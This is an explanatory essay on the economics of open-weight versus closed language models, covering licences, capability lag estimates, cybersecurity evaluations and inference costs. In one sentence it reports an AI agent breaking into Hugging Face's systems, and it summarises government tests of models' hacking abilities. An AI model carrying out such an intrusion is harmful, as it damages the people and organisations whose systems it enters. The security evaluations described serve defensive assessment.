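# Whether a leading AI lab's advantage makes free open-weight language models uneconomic

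## What would make a free model uneconomic?

A large language model is a program that writes text or computer code in reply to a request. Its abilities depend on its parameters, or weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers. The developer sets these numbers through training, which means running enormous amounts of text through the program and adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference.

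The strongest models from the leading labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are closed, meaning the labs sell access to them but keep their parameters private. Other companies, including Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, release many of their models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters and run the model. Some analysts expect the leading labs' advantage in quality, computing power and money to eventually make open-weight models not worth using, hosting or building, even though they are free to download.

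### The download is free and the answers are not

An online shop might use a model to draft replies to customers' emails. The shop's software reaches the model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, and the shop pays by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a short word. For each email, the model reads about 2,000 tokens (the message, the order history and the returns policy) and writes a reply of 500. In July 2026, Moonshot's new open-weight model, Kimi K3, cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, according to the analyst Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* At those prices, one reply costs about 1.35 cents and ten thousand cost $135.

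The shop pays that $135 for computing time, since the model itself is free to download. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models, as iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* reported. No small shop will buy those, so it goes to a host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines and sells access.

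A fixed cost stays the same however much a company sells, while a marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. Training is a fixed cost. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) describes training as thousands of high-performance chips running without a break for weeks or months. Moonshot spent the same on training K3 whether the shop sends one email or a million. Inference is a marginal cost, because every reply occupies a chip for a while. When Moonshot published K3, it gave away the result of its training, but each reply still costs money to produce. Thompson observes that this sets AI apart from most software, where an extra copy costs almost nothing to make or deliver.

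The price of a token is also a poor guide to what the shop ends up paying. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model on sale at the same time, cost $5 and $30 per million tokens, so the same reply would cost 2.5 cents. But many models now reason before they answer, and the buyer pays for that intermediate text too. If K3 needed about 1,270 tokens for a reply that Sol finished in 500, the two replies would cost the same. Thompson wrote that K3 reportedly does use significantly more tokens than Sol, enough to cancel its lower price. The relevant measure for a buyer is therefore cost per task, counting every token the model uses to finish it.

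### Open-weight is less than open source

People often call open-weight models "open source", but the difference matters for the economics. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, points out that a developer who publishes only the weights withholds the training code and training data. Outsiders can run and adapt such a model, but they cannot repeat the process that produced it.

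The Open Source Initiative counts a model as open source if its maker releases the software that prepared the data, the software that trained the model, the resulting parameters, and all the training data it can legally share (*Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*). Volunteers who tested this definition on existing models passed five, including Pythia and OLMo, both from research non-profits, and failed Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. Stronger recent releases also fall short. None of the sixteen notable open releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the definition requires.

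Licences also limit how free models can be used. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months (Willison, 2026). Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must also display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Use inside a company is exempt from both requirements. RedMonk, an analyst firm, would call models under a licence like this "weights available" and keep "open weights" for models under a true open-source licence. Common usage is looser. Mozilla, for example, counts a model as open if anyone can download its weights, and K3 is open by that definition.

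This matters little to the shop, which needs only a model that runs, but it matters a good deal for the future of free models. When open-source software is abandoned, other programmers can continue developing it from the source code. They can also keep adapting an abandoned open-weight model, but to build a new one of the same kind they would have to assemble the data, work out the method and pay for the training themselves.

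### How a lead could squeeze out free models

The leading labs describe their advantage as a self-reinforcing cycle. Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that spending on computing power produces better models, which attract customers, whose payments fund more computing power. By her figures, OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts between 2023 and 2025, while its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar took this parallel rise as a sign that more capacity would have brought faster growth. She may be right, but the same figures would fit a company that adds capacity as fast as its sales justify.

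Her later essays brought in costs. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), from July, she reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped rewrite the software that serves OpenAI's models and so cut the cost of serving them by 20 percent. By September Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, was arguing that the company's advantages "compound". Her subject throughout is OpenAI's growth, and the extension to free models comes from others. Put together, the whole argument has five premises:

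1. The labs with the best models and the most computing power win the most customers.
2. Serving more customers lowers the cost of each answer, because busy machines and shared engineering work out cheaper per request.
3. Those customers also pay for the next training run, which renews the lead.
4. With lower costs, the labs can sell any given level of ability for less than the host of a free model has to charge, so users leave the free models.
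5. Hosts with no users drop the free models, and whoever was paying to train them loses the reason to go on.

Thompson comes closest to stating all of this. He argues that a leading lab serves a given level of ability for months before an open-weight rival reaches it, and uses that time to make it cheaper to serve, so the lab is best placed to win the market for older abilities as well as the newest. He illustrates the danger with three suppliers of an identical good. Supplier A can make ten units at $10 each, B ten at $15, and C ten at $20, and customers want 25 units at a price of $20. All three sell at $20. A earns $10 a unit and B earns $5, but C sells its five units at cost, has nothing left over for research or debt, and eventually goes bankrupt.

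In the example, C makes sales only because A and B run out of capacity. If A could make enough for everybody, it could charge just under $15 and neither rival would sell a unit. Thompson concedes that the leading labs were nowhere near that position in 2026. Customers wanted more from the best models than the labs had chips to supply, so prices were far above cost and hosts of free models could do business at lower prices. His forecast depends on the shortage ending and on his belief that Chinese models are no cheaper to run than Sol or Anthropic's Fable. He gives reasons for that belief but no cost figures.

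Leaks of knowledge also weaken the premise that customers' money renews the lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how researchers gossip, change employers and rebuild other labs' inventions from scraps of public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. According to Mozilla, the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models was about four months in September 2026. A lab can therefore use its revenue to build a new lead every year without keeping any of them for long.

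Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects the best closed labs always to make the most efficient models at a given cost, but he doesn't expect free models to fade. He thinks the businesses built around open models will be worth more in total than OpenAI and Anthropic, because companies will pick a model that is good enough for a narrow job and keep using it.

### The opposite forecast, from inside Google

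A well-known leaked Google document from 2023 gave the opposite warning, that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) named the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, and traced the title to the investor Warren Buffett's idea of an economic moat.

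Sernau's evidence came from a few weeks in the spring of that year. In early March someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a model Meta had meant for researchers. Academics and hobbyists began to improve it with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of changes on top of existing weights without altering them. A round of changes cost about $100. One of the resulting models, Koala, was trained at Berkeley for that price, and human judges preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau concluded that Google could not win by competing directly with free models, and that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one of comparable quality existed.

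Some of this has aged badly. The $100 covered only the adaptation of a model that Meta had already paid for. Sernau expected cheap updates to accumulate until full retraining was seldom worth it. The comparisons with ChatGPT also made the open models look better than they were, because they relied on people's opinions of chat replies. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) later scored models of that period on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Meta's larger follow-up, Llama 2, got 39.9 points, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Buyers were also willing to pay for closed models. Nagle and Yue found that these took about 80 percent of the tokens and over 95 percent of the revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to hundreds of models.

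Sernau's claim that the gap would keep closing has held up better. Cloutier and colleagues distinguish three periods, each beginning with a closed model, and the time open-weight models took to match that model roughly halved from one period to the next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects this framing altogether. In 2025 he called open source a "red herring", as The Decoder reported, and denied that "commoditization" applies to AI at all.

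### Three tests: user, host and developer

Whether a free model is economic depends on the party considered, because the user, the host and the developer each have different costs.

A free model is worth using if it does the job for less than any closed model would, counting all costs. Friar's July essay sensibly measures this as the cost of a successful outcome, including time, retries, oversight and errors. Suppose a shop employee checks every draft, at 40 cents in wages per check, and asks for a new one until the draft is right. Suppose also that K3 gets it right 90 percent of the time and Sol 95 percent. These rates are invented, but for any rates, the cost of a usable reply is the cost of one attempt, including the check, divided by the share of attempts that succeed. K3 then costs 45.9 cents per usable reply and Sol 44.7, so Sol is cheaper overall despite its higher price per attempt.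 If an automatic check that costs almost nothing replaces the employee, K3 is cheaper, at 1.5 cents against 2.6. A lead in quality therefore matters most where mistakes are expensive to find or repair.

Some users also want things that a lower price can't provide. Thompson recounts how an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for distributing open-weight models. Guardrails on closed American models hindered the security team's investigation, so the team ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own machines to work through more than 17,000 logs.

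Hosting a free model is economic if customers' payments cover the host's chips, electricity and staff. The host has no training costs to recover. But any competitor can download the same files, and Nagle and Yue show that hosts of the same model push each other's prices down towards the cost of computing. Willison counted seven hosts offering K3 on OpenRouter by 27 July 2026, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Hosting becomes uneconomic if a closed lab sells equally good work for less than the host's computing cost, or if the host has too few customers to keep 64 or more accelerators busy.

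The developer has to fund its next model. Moonshot sells access to K3, but so do other companies that host it, and a price that competition holds near the cost of computing leaves little for research. The clause about large hosts in K3's licence looks like an attempt to recover some of that money. Otherwise the developer needs a backer with its own reasons to pay, such as a government. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi sees industrial policy behind the rise of China's open-model labs. Lambert doubts that any single backer will last, and argued in Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* that a group of companies sharing the bill is the only stable way to fund open models near the frontier, meaning the highest capability available at the time.

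An existing model can pass the user's test and the host's test even if its developer fails. Thompson's supplier C goes bankrupt because it has to cover both its running costs and its past research. With an open-weight model, different companies bear those costs. If Moonshot closed tomorrow, the money it spent on K3 would be gone, but the hosts would still have the files, each reply would take as much computing as before, and the shop could go on paying 1.35 cents for it. Funding can therefore run out while use of the free models is still growing, which reverses the order in the five premises. A developer can also stop publishing without failing. Alibaba withheld the weights of its best models earlier in 2026, but by July, on Thompson's reading, it appeared to have changed its mind.

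The developer's failure would eventually affect users. An abandoned model no longer improves, although hosts may still find cheaper ways to run it, and competing models get cheaper in the meantime. Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about sixtyfold over 45 months. If K3 were abandoned, it would stay economic until somebody sold the same ability for less than K3 costs to run. For some users it would stay economic longer, if Lambert is right that companies seldom replace a model that already works.

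## How far behind are open-weight models?

The argument against free models starts from the leading labs' head start. Researchers express this as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching the same level. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months. They differ partly because open-weight models are better at some tasks than others, but much of the difference comes from how researchers measure the lag.

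### How to count a lag

*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, measures the lag on 17 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For most of them, it measures how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed model each time the closed model's score crosses another five percentage points. For example, OpenAI's closed o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, reached scores on several benchmarks that no earlier model had reached. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 reached them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

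This method can only measure the length of leads that have already ended. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the strongest closed model on sale in early December 2026, and nobody will know how long its lead lasted until an open-weight model matches it.

The measured lag also depends on the day it is counted. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 4 November 2026. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), it was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had been out for 64 days. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag measured on release day will usually be shorter than one averaged over every day of the year.

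### Three to six months on general ability

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it compared the best closed and best open-weight scores since January 2023 and found that open-weight models trailed by an average of 3.5 months (90 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). The gap varied widely. Lags of about a year occurred only early in that period, when DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

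In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated its calculation for the first five months of the year. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, the best open-weight model was four months behind and scored 8 points lower than the best closed model, about the difference between GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

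The four-month estimate depends heavily on what counts as "significantly better". Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and treated an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the estimated lag is six months. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because it falls within the error range of the October figure and Epoch averaged differently the second time.

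Mozilla got a similar answer from different data, finding open-weight models about 4.4 months behind. It fitted trends to results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time.

Another widely used measure is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that the lag on this index peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to 3.4 months by June 2026. That June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend half in jest and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He also calculated the lag separately for 18 Artificial Analysis benchmarks and found that the average had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the lag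 was 93 days by Raschka's count, on a related index that Artificial Analysis built for comparing models over time.

Different tests can give different lags for the same model. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On the Intelligence Index it matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old. After running its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). In cybersecurity, CAISI found it similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

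### Who makes the best open-weight models

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was the strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026. It scored 337 on the index Raschka used, against 368 for Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December, scored 323. Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached that level in June, 177 days before Raschka's count. The best American open-weight model was therefore about three months behind the best Chinese one and six months behind the best closed one.

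Amazon's launch figures mostly agree with this order. Kimi beat Ergo on eight of nine public benchmarks. Ergo won on all three of Amazon's internal test sets, which draw on work from Amazon's own businesses. Amazon says it kept the data out of training, but a model it built for such work may still have an advantage. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reported that Ergo came fourth among open models and 32nd among all models on another ranking, the Agent Arena Index. It was only four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines Lab, another American company.

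Z.ai's GLM 5.3 is Kimi's main Chinese rival and scores highest of the open-weight models on Epoch's cybersecurity index. France's Mistral Large 4, Europe's best-known open-weight model, trails Kimi, Ergo and GLM on most of the benchmarks Amazon reported. Chinese labs have held the open-weight lead for a while. When the LessWrong analysis excluded open models made outside China, its results since July 2024 hardly changed.

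### Cybersecurity, the most closely tested skill

Governments closely watch how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability, because once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it or restore its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore runs the same tests on both. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from a range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

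The shorter figure comes from 70 tasks that each test a skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The longer figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack alone. One network requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending with the same result as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks and because a stall may reflect poor long-range planning as much as poor hacking.

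Other groups' results fall in the same range. In October, Epoch found GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The model scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Lyptus Research, which measured the length of hacking tasks that models can finish, put open models 5.7 months behind (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*).

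Open-weight models lag much further in some skills. When NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, tested whether Kimi K3 could write attacks that take over a target machine, the model succeeded in none of 41 attempts. The best models averaged 20 successes.

In July AISI had warned that its figures could not show whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By the end of the year, one had. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, covers three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's weights came out in November, a lag of about five months. Neither model finished the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the ability of freely available models had risen. This result weighs against the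 argument that a lead helps a lab pull further ahead, since the leaders had just made some of the largest advances AISI had seen and the followers still caught up after about the usual delay.

### Why the counts differ

Scores on public benchmarks can rise faster than a model's ability, because developers can train on tasks that closely resemble the test or fail to remove the test's own questions from their training data. The LessWrong analysis compared nine benchmarks whose questions are public with eight that are at least partly private. Open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the others.

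Some of that difference may not be real. People who run private tests often use outside hosts for open-weight models to keep the questions secret, and a host's faulty set-up can lower the scores. Closed labs have also had some access to supposedly private material, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Either effect would make the lag look longer than it is. Private benchmarks also tend to pose harder reasoning problems, so the comparison can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of difficulty.

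Amazon's figures help separate the two. The scores below are percentages, except those for AutomationBench, which has its own scale. Amazon ran most of the tests itself.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | GPT-5.5 (closed, April) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public, software | 77.9 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 71.2 | 75.2 |
| AutomationBench, public, office work | 73.3 | 70.0 | 47.3 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
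| Terminal-Bench Science, public, science | 35.7 | 21.3 | 6.3 | 67.9 | 70.2 |
| ProgramBench, public, software | 24.1 | 23.5 | 10.1 | 54.8 | 63.5 |
| AI SWE, private, software | 58.6 | 65.4 | 55.3 | 80.8 | 78.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon, private, very long tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.3 | 44.9 | 72.6 |

Kimi beats every closed model in the table on DeepSWE, but Fable 5.2 succeeds more than five times as often as Kimi on Amazon's private set of very long tasks. Training for public tests can't be the whole explanation for this difference, because the closed models are also far ahead on Terminal-Bench Science and ProgramBench, which are public. DeepSWE has also stopped separating models well. GPT-5.5 is only six points behind Fable 5.2 on it, despite belonging to the previous generation. Once most good models pass an easy test, the lag on that test shrinks, even if the lag on harder tests doesn't. Amazon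 has a product to sell, but its results show its own model far behind the closed ones, which makes the gaps easier to believe.

Open-weight models also seem to lag in everyday work. Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks from its staff's work, and Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Cloutier and colleagues at the analysis firm SemiAnalysis still preferred Fable 5 for daily use after Kimi K3 beat it on their own mix of benchmarks. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

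The gap depends on the task. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 took first place on a leaderboard where developers compare website code without knowing which model wrote it. On a test of professional work graded by experts, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points. If Elo ratings work here as they do in chess, experts would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63 percent of the time. When models had to find several facts scattered through a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent.

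### The same lag can mean a wider distance

A lag in months doesn't show how much the leading models improved in that time, but METR's measure of task length can be used to calculate this. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every *d* months, and open-weight models are *L* months behind, then closed models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long. Mozilla's figures are a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, so closed models can handle tasks 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as long.

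If progress speeds up and the lag stays the same, the ratio between the lengths of tasks that closed and open models can handle grows. Lyptus found that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubled every 9.8 months measured from 2019, and every 5.7 months measured from 2024. With a lag of 5.7 months, closed models would be ahead by a factor of 1.5 at the slower pace and 2 at the faster one. The gap in hours grows even at a steady pace. Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of about 12 hours, so a model behind by a factor of 1.74 would manage about 7. After one more doubling with the same lag, the figures would be 24 hours and 14, and the gap would have grown from 5 hours to 10.

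Progress at the closed labs seems to have sped up in late 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 14 points above Ergo on Raschka's index and 31 points below Fable 5.2, yet each gap corresponds to about three months of progress at those labs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's own index, above what the earlier trend predicted. The difference is most extreme on Amazon's very long tasks, where Kimi completes fewer than a fifth as many as Fable 5.2. Kimi already does better on them than GPT-5.5, released in April, so its lag there is probably under seven months.

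By contrast, Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up on this measure in about eleven months. Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and Dborin's extrapolation to zero is a reason to distrust such projections.

How much the gap matters depends on the length of the job. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that it mattered for jobs that would take a person roughly eight to twelve hours. Either kind of model could do shorter jobs, and neither could reliably do longer ones. A company that wants to hand over a day's programming is within that range, while an online shop drafting email replies is far below it.

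### Models the labs have not released

All these counts start on the day a closed model became available, but the lab had the model before that. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the public could use Fable 5. Labs hold models back for safety testing, for commercial reasons or to keep rivals from learning from them, and Epoch says this is one reason its estimate may be too low. AISI also notes that Mythos 5, which Kimi matched, is not Anthropic's most capable model.

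Adding 114 days to Kimi's 93-day lag would bring it to almost seven months, but would overstate how far behind Moonshot was, because Moonshot also had its model before it published the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available as a service in October, weeks before anyone could download it, and Moonshot must have finished training it even earlier. A fair comparison would measure the time between the ends of the two training runs, but labs seldom publish those dates.

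The public lag matters to buyers because they can't buy an unreleased model. The private lead also matters for labs' costs, because a lab can use a strong model to work on its own software before selling it, much as OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to help cut its serving costs. While the model stays private, rivals also can't train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation.

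## What does it cost to run a model, and why does scale matter?

OpenAI's 20 percent cut in serving costs threatens free models only if the companies that host them can't make similar savings. The cost of producing a token depends mainly on what the machine costs per hour, how many tokens it produces per second while working, and how much of the time it has work to do:

cost per million tokens = (hourly machine cost × 1,000,000) ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × share of time busy)

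### One day at DeepSeek

Few companies publish the numbers in this formula. DeepSeek did so in early 2025 for the service behind its open-weight models V3 and R1, and Atlas Cloud, which hosts such models, reproduces the account in *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. DeepSeek used servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each and assumed a rent of $2 per chip per hour, or $16 per server. A server writing answers averaged about 14,800 tokens a second, or 53.3 million an hour, so a million tokens cost $0.30. If the same server had work only a tenth of the time, the rent would not change and a million tokens would cost $3.

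The $0.30 covers only the servers that generate text. DeepSeek used other servers to process the incoming text, at about 73,700 tokens a second each, which cost $0.06 per million tokens. Over 24 hours at the end of February 2025, users sent 608 billion tokens and received 168 billion. At those average speeds, the work needs about 96 servers for input and 131 for output, and the total of 227 is close to the 226.75 that DeepSeek reported. Together the servers cost $87,072 for the day, or $0.52 per million tokens generated.

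At these rates, the online shop's email reply (2,000 tokens read and 500 written) would cost 0.027 cents to produce. The shop pays 1.35 cents for a reply from Kimi K3. Some of the difference arises because K3 has about four times as many parameters as R1 and a host has costs besides rent. But DeepSeek's figures also leave room for a wide profit margin. If DeepSeek had charged R1's prices for every token, it would have brought in $562,027 that day, a profit of 545 percent on the cost of the machines. DeepSeek's *Open Infra Index* (2025) lists the same margin. Actual revenue was much lower, because the chat apps were free, V3 was cheaper than R1 and DeepSeek gave discounts at night.

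### Why large operators get more from each machine

The largest saving comes from batching, which means processing many customers' requests at once. To write one token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from its memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. A chip that writes 32 answers at once fetches the parameters once per step and produces 32 tokens. *Inference characteristics of Llama*, a 2023 analysis by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, measured the effect on Meta's open-weight Llama 2 with two Nvidia A100 chips. A million written tokens cost about $67 when requests were processed one at a time and $3.10 when they were processed 32 at a time.

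Reading a prompt is cheap even for a single customer, because all the prompt's tokens pass through the model together and share one fetch of the weights from memory. This is one reason DeepSeek's reading cost a fifth as much per token as its writing.

Large batches make customers wait. In Cursor's tests, the delay before the first word grew from 0.2 to 6.4 seconds as the batch went from 1 request to 32. Each customer's answer also arrives more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能*, a benchmark of performance per dollar, puts the cost of running R1 on Nvidia's B200 chip at $0.66 per million tokens if each user receives 78 tokens a second, $2.16 at 143 and $5.80 at 207. According to mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference*, many hosts sell the same model as both a cheap slow service and an expensive fast one. So a closed lab's model may look cheaper or more expensive than a free one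 simply because the two sellers chose different speeds.

A machine can only batch requests that arrive at about the same time, so it also needs steady demand. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) sent requests at different rates to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on an Nvidia H100 chip, which rents for $6.98 an hour on Microsoft's cloud. The model read 512 tokens and wrote 256 for each request.

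| Requests per second | Cost per million tokens written | Median wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 seconds |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.56 seconds |

One request a second is 86,400 a day, more than eight times the volume of a shop that answers ten thousand emails a day. Nearly all of the saving from scale comes by 25 requests a second, and beyond 50, extra customers mostly lengthen the queue.

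An operator with many customers has steadier demand, because some customers' busy periods are partly offset by others' quiet ones. Suppose each customer needs one unit of computing on average, with a standard deviation of one unit, and that customers' needs are independent. With *N* customers, the average total demand is *N* and the standard deviation is √*N*. An operator with enough machines to meet demand two standard deviations above the average will use 1 ÷ (1 + 2/√*N*) of its capacity on average. This is 33 percent for one customer, 83 percent for a hundred and 98 percent for ten thousand. Growing from one customer to a hundred therefore cuts the cost per token by 60 percent, but growing from a hundred to ten thousand cuts it by only 15 percent.

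Real customers are less independent than this, since most of them work during the day. DeepSeek's average of 227 servers was 82 percent of its peak of 278, and at night it moved spare servers to research and training. Keeping all 278 on customer service around the clock would have cost 23 percent more. A host that trains no models can't use its spare machines this way, but it can look for customers in other time zones or sell its idle hours at a discount. Patil notes that large labs charge about half price for work that can wait.

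Operators also avoid processing the same text twice. If the shop puts its returns policy at the start of every prompt, the operator can cache the model's intermediate results for that passage and reload them for the next email. On the day for which DeepSeek published figures, 56 percent of the tokens its users sent came from the cache. When Patil sent groups of prompts with identical openings, caching cut the cost by 20 to 22 percent on a full machine and made almost no difference on a quiet one. The savings depend mostly on how repetitive the requests are, so a medium-sized host can benefit too.

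The design of most large open-weight models raises the number of customers needed to run them economically. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into blocks, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. V3 and R1 use about 37 billion of their 671 billion parameters per token. This saves arithmetic, but different customers' tokens use different experts, so a chip processing a large batch must fetch almost the whole model from memory. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), from a German AI company, concludes that such models need significantly more users to reach the same economy of scale.

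DeepSeek's remedy is to spread the experts over 144 chips, or 18 servers. Each chip holds about two experts per layer and processes the tokens that need them, from any customer. Since each customer received 20 to 22 tokens a second, a server was generating around 700 answers at once and a group of 18 servers around 12,700. Adding chips doesn't produce this saving by itself. When Patil ran Mixtral, an older mixture-of-experts model, on four A100 chips in the ordinary way, each token cost 50 percent more than on two.

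Large operators also pay less per hour for their chips. SemiAnalysis puts the hourly cost of a B200 at $1.95 for a cloud company that owns it, while Patil's H100, an older chip, cost $6.98 an hour to rent on demand. Google goes further by designing its own chips. Smaller customers can get some of this saving by reserving machines for a long period or accepting ones that the cloud may take back at short notice. By Patil's figures, this costs 30 to 70 percent of the normal rent. A long reservation is only worthwhile if the customer can keep the machine busy.

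### Can hosts of free models match the labs?

In 2023, Cursor made an early version of the case against free models by comparing the cost of running Llama 2 with the price of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model it considered closest in ability. Llama cost less than a third as much for reading. For writing, OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens, and Llama cost more than that even in batches of 32 requests. Cursor recommended free models for jobs with a lot of reading and little writing, such as sorting documents, and GPT-3.5 for most others. It argued that large batches need steady work, which most startups don't have, and that even a company renting machines as needed would probably use only half their capacity.

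Although OpenAI backed Cursor, Cursor published its measurements in detail, and its point about small companies still holds. But the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's costs were lower, because it is between Cursor's cost and OpenAI's price, and OpenAI may have been selling at a loss.

Cursor also guessed that closed labs might be running their models cheaply by storing parameters at lower precision, using mixture-of-experts models, having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check, and using separate machines for reading prompts and writing output. Operators of free models can now do all four. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how the team behind SGLang, a free program for serving models, ran V3 on 96 H100 chips using methods and code that DeepSeek had published. Each server wrote 22,300 tokens a second,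 which at $2 per chip-hour costs $0.20 per million. The output was about five times that of the same chips under a more conventional arrangement, and the team came within 7 percent of DeepSeek's own test speeds for both reading and writing. A real service would cost more, since these tests used full machines and prompts of a uniform length.

The software now arrives quickly too. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, SGLang could serve it the same day (LMSYS, 2026). But early versions can be poor. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement in 26 days, so some of the first hosts were wasting nearly all of their machines' potential. A closed lab can do this work before it launches a model. It can also use everything that DeepSeek and LMSYS publish while keeping its own improvements private. The labs therefore have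 a real advantage in software, but it amounts to a lead of months and a percentage gain in efficiency, and the basic economies of scale are open to anyone with enough customers.

### Own server, specialist host or large cloud

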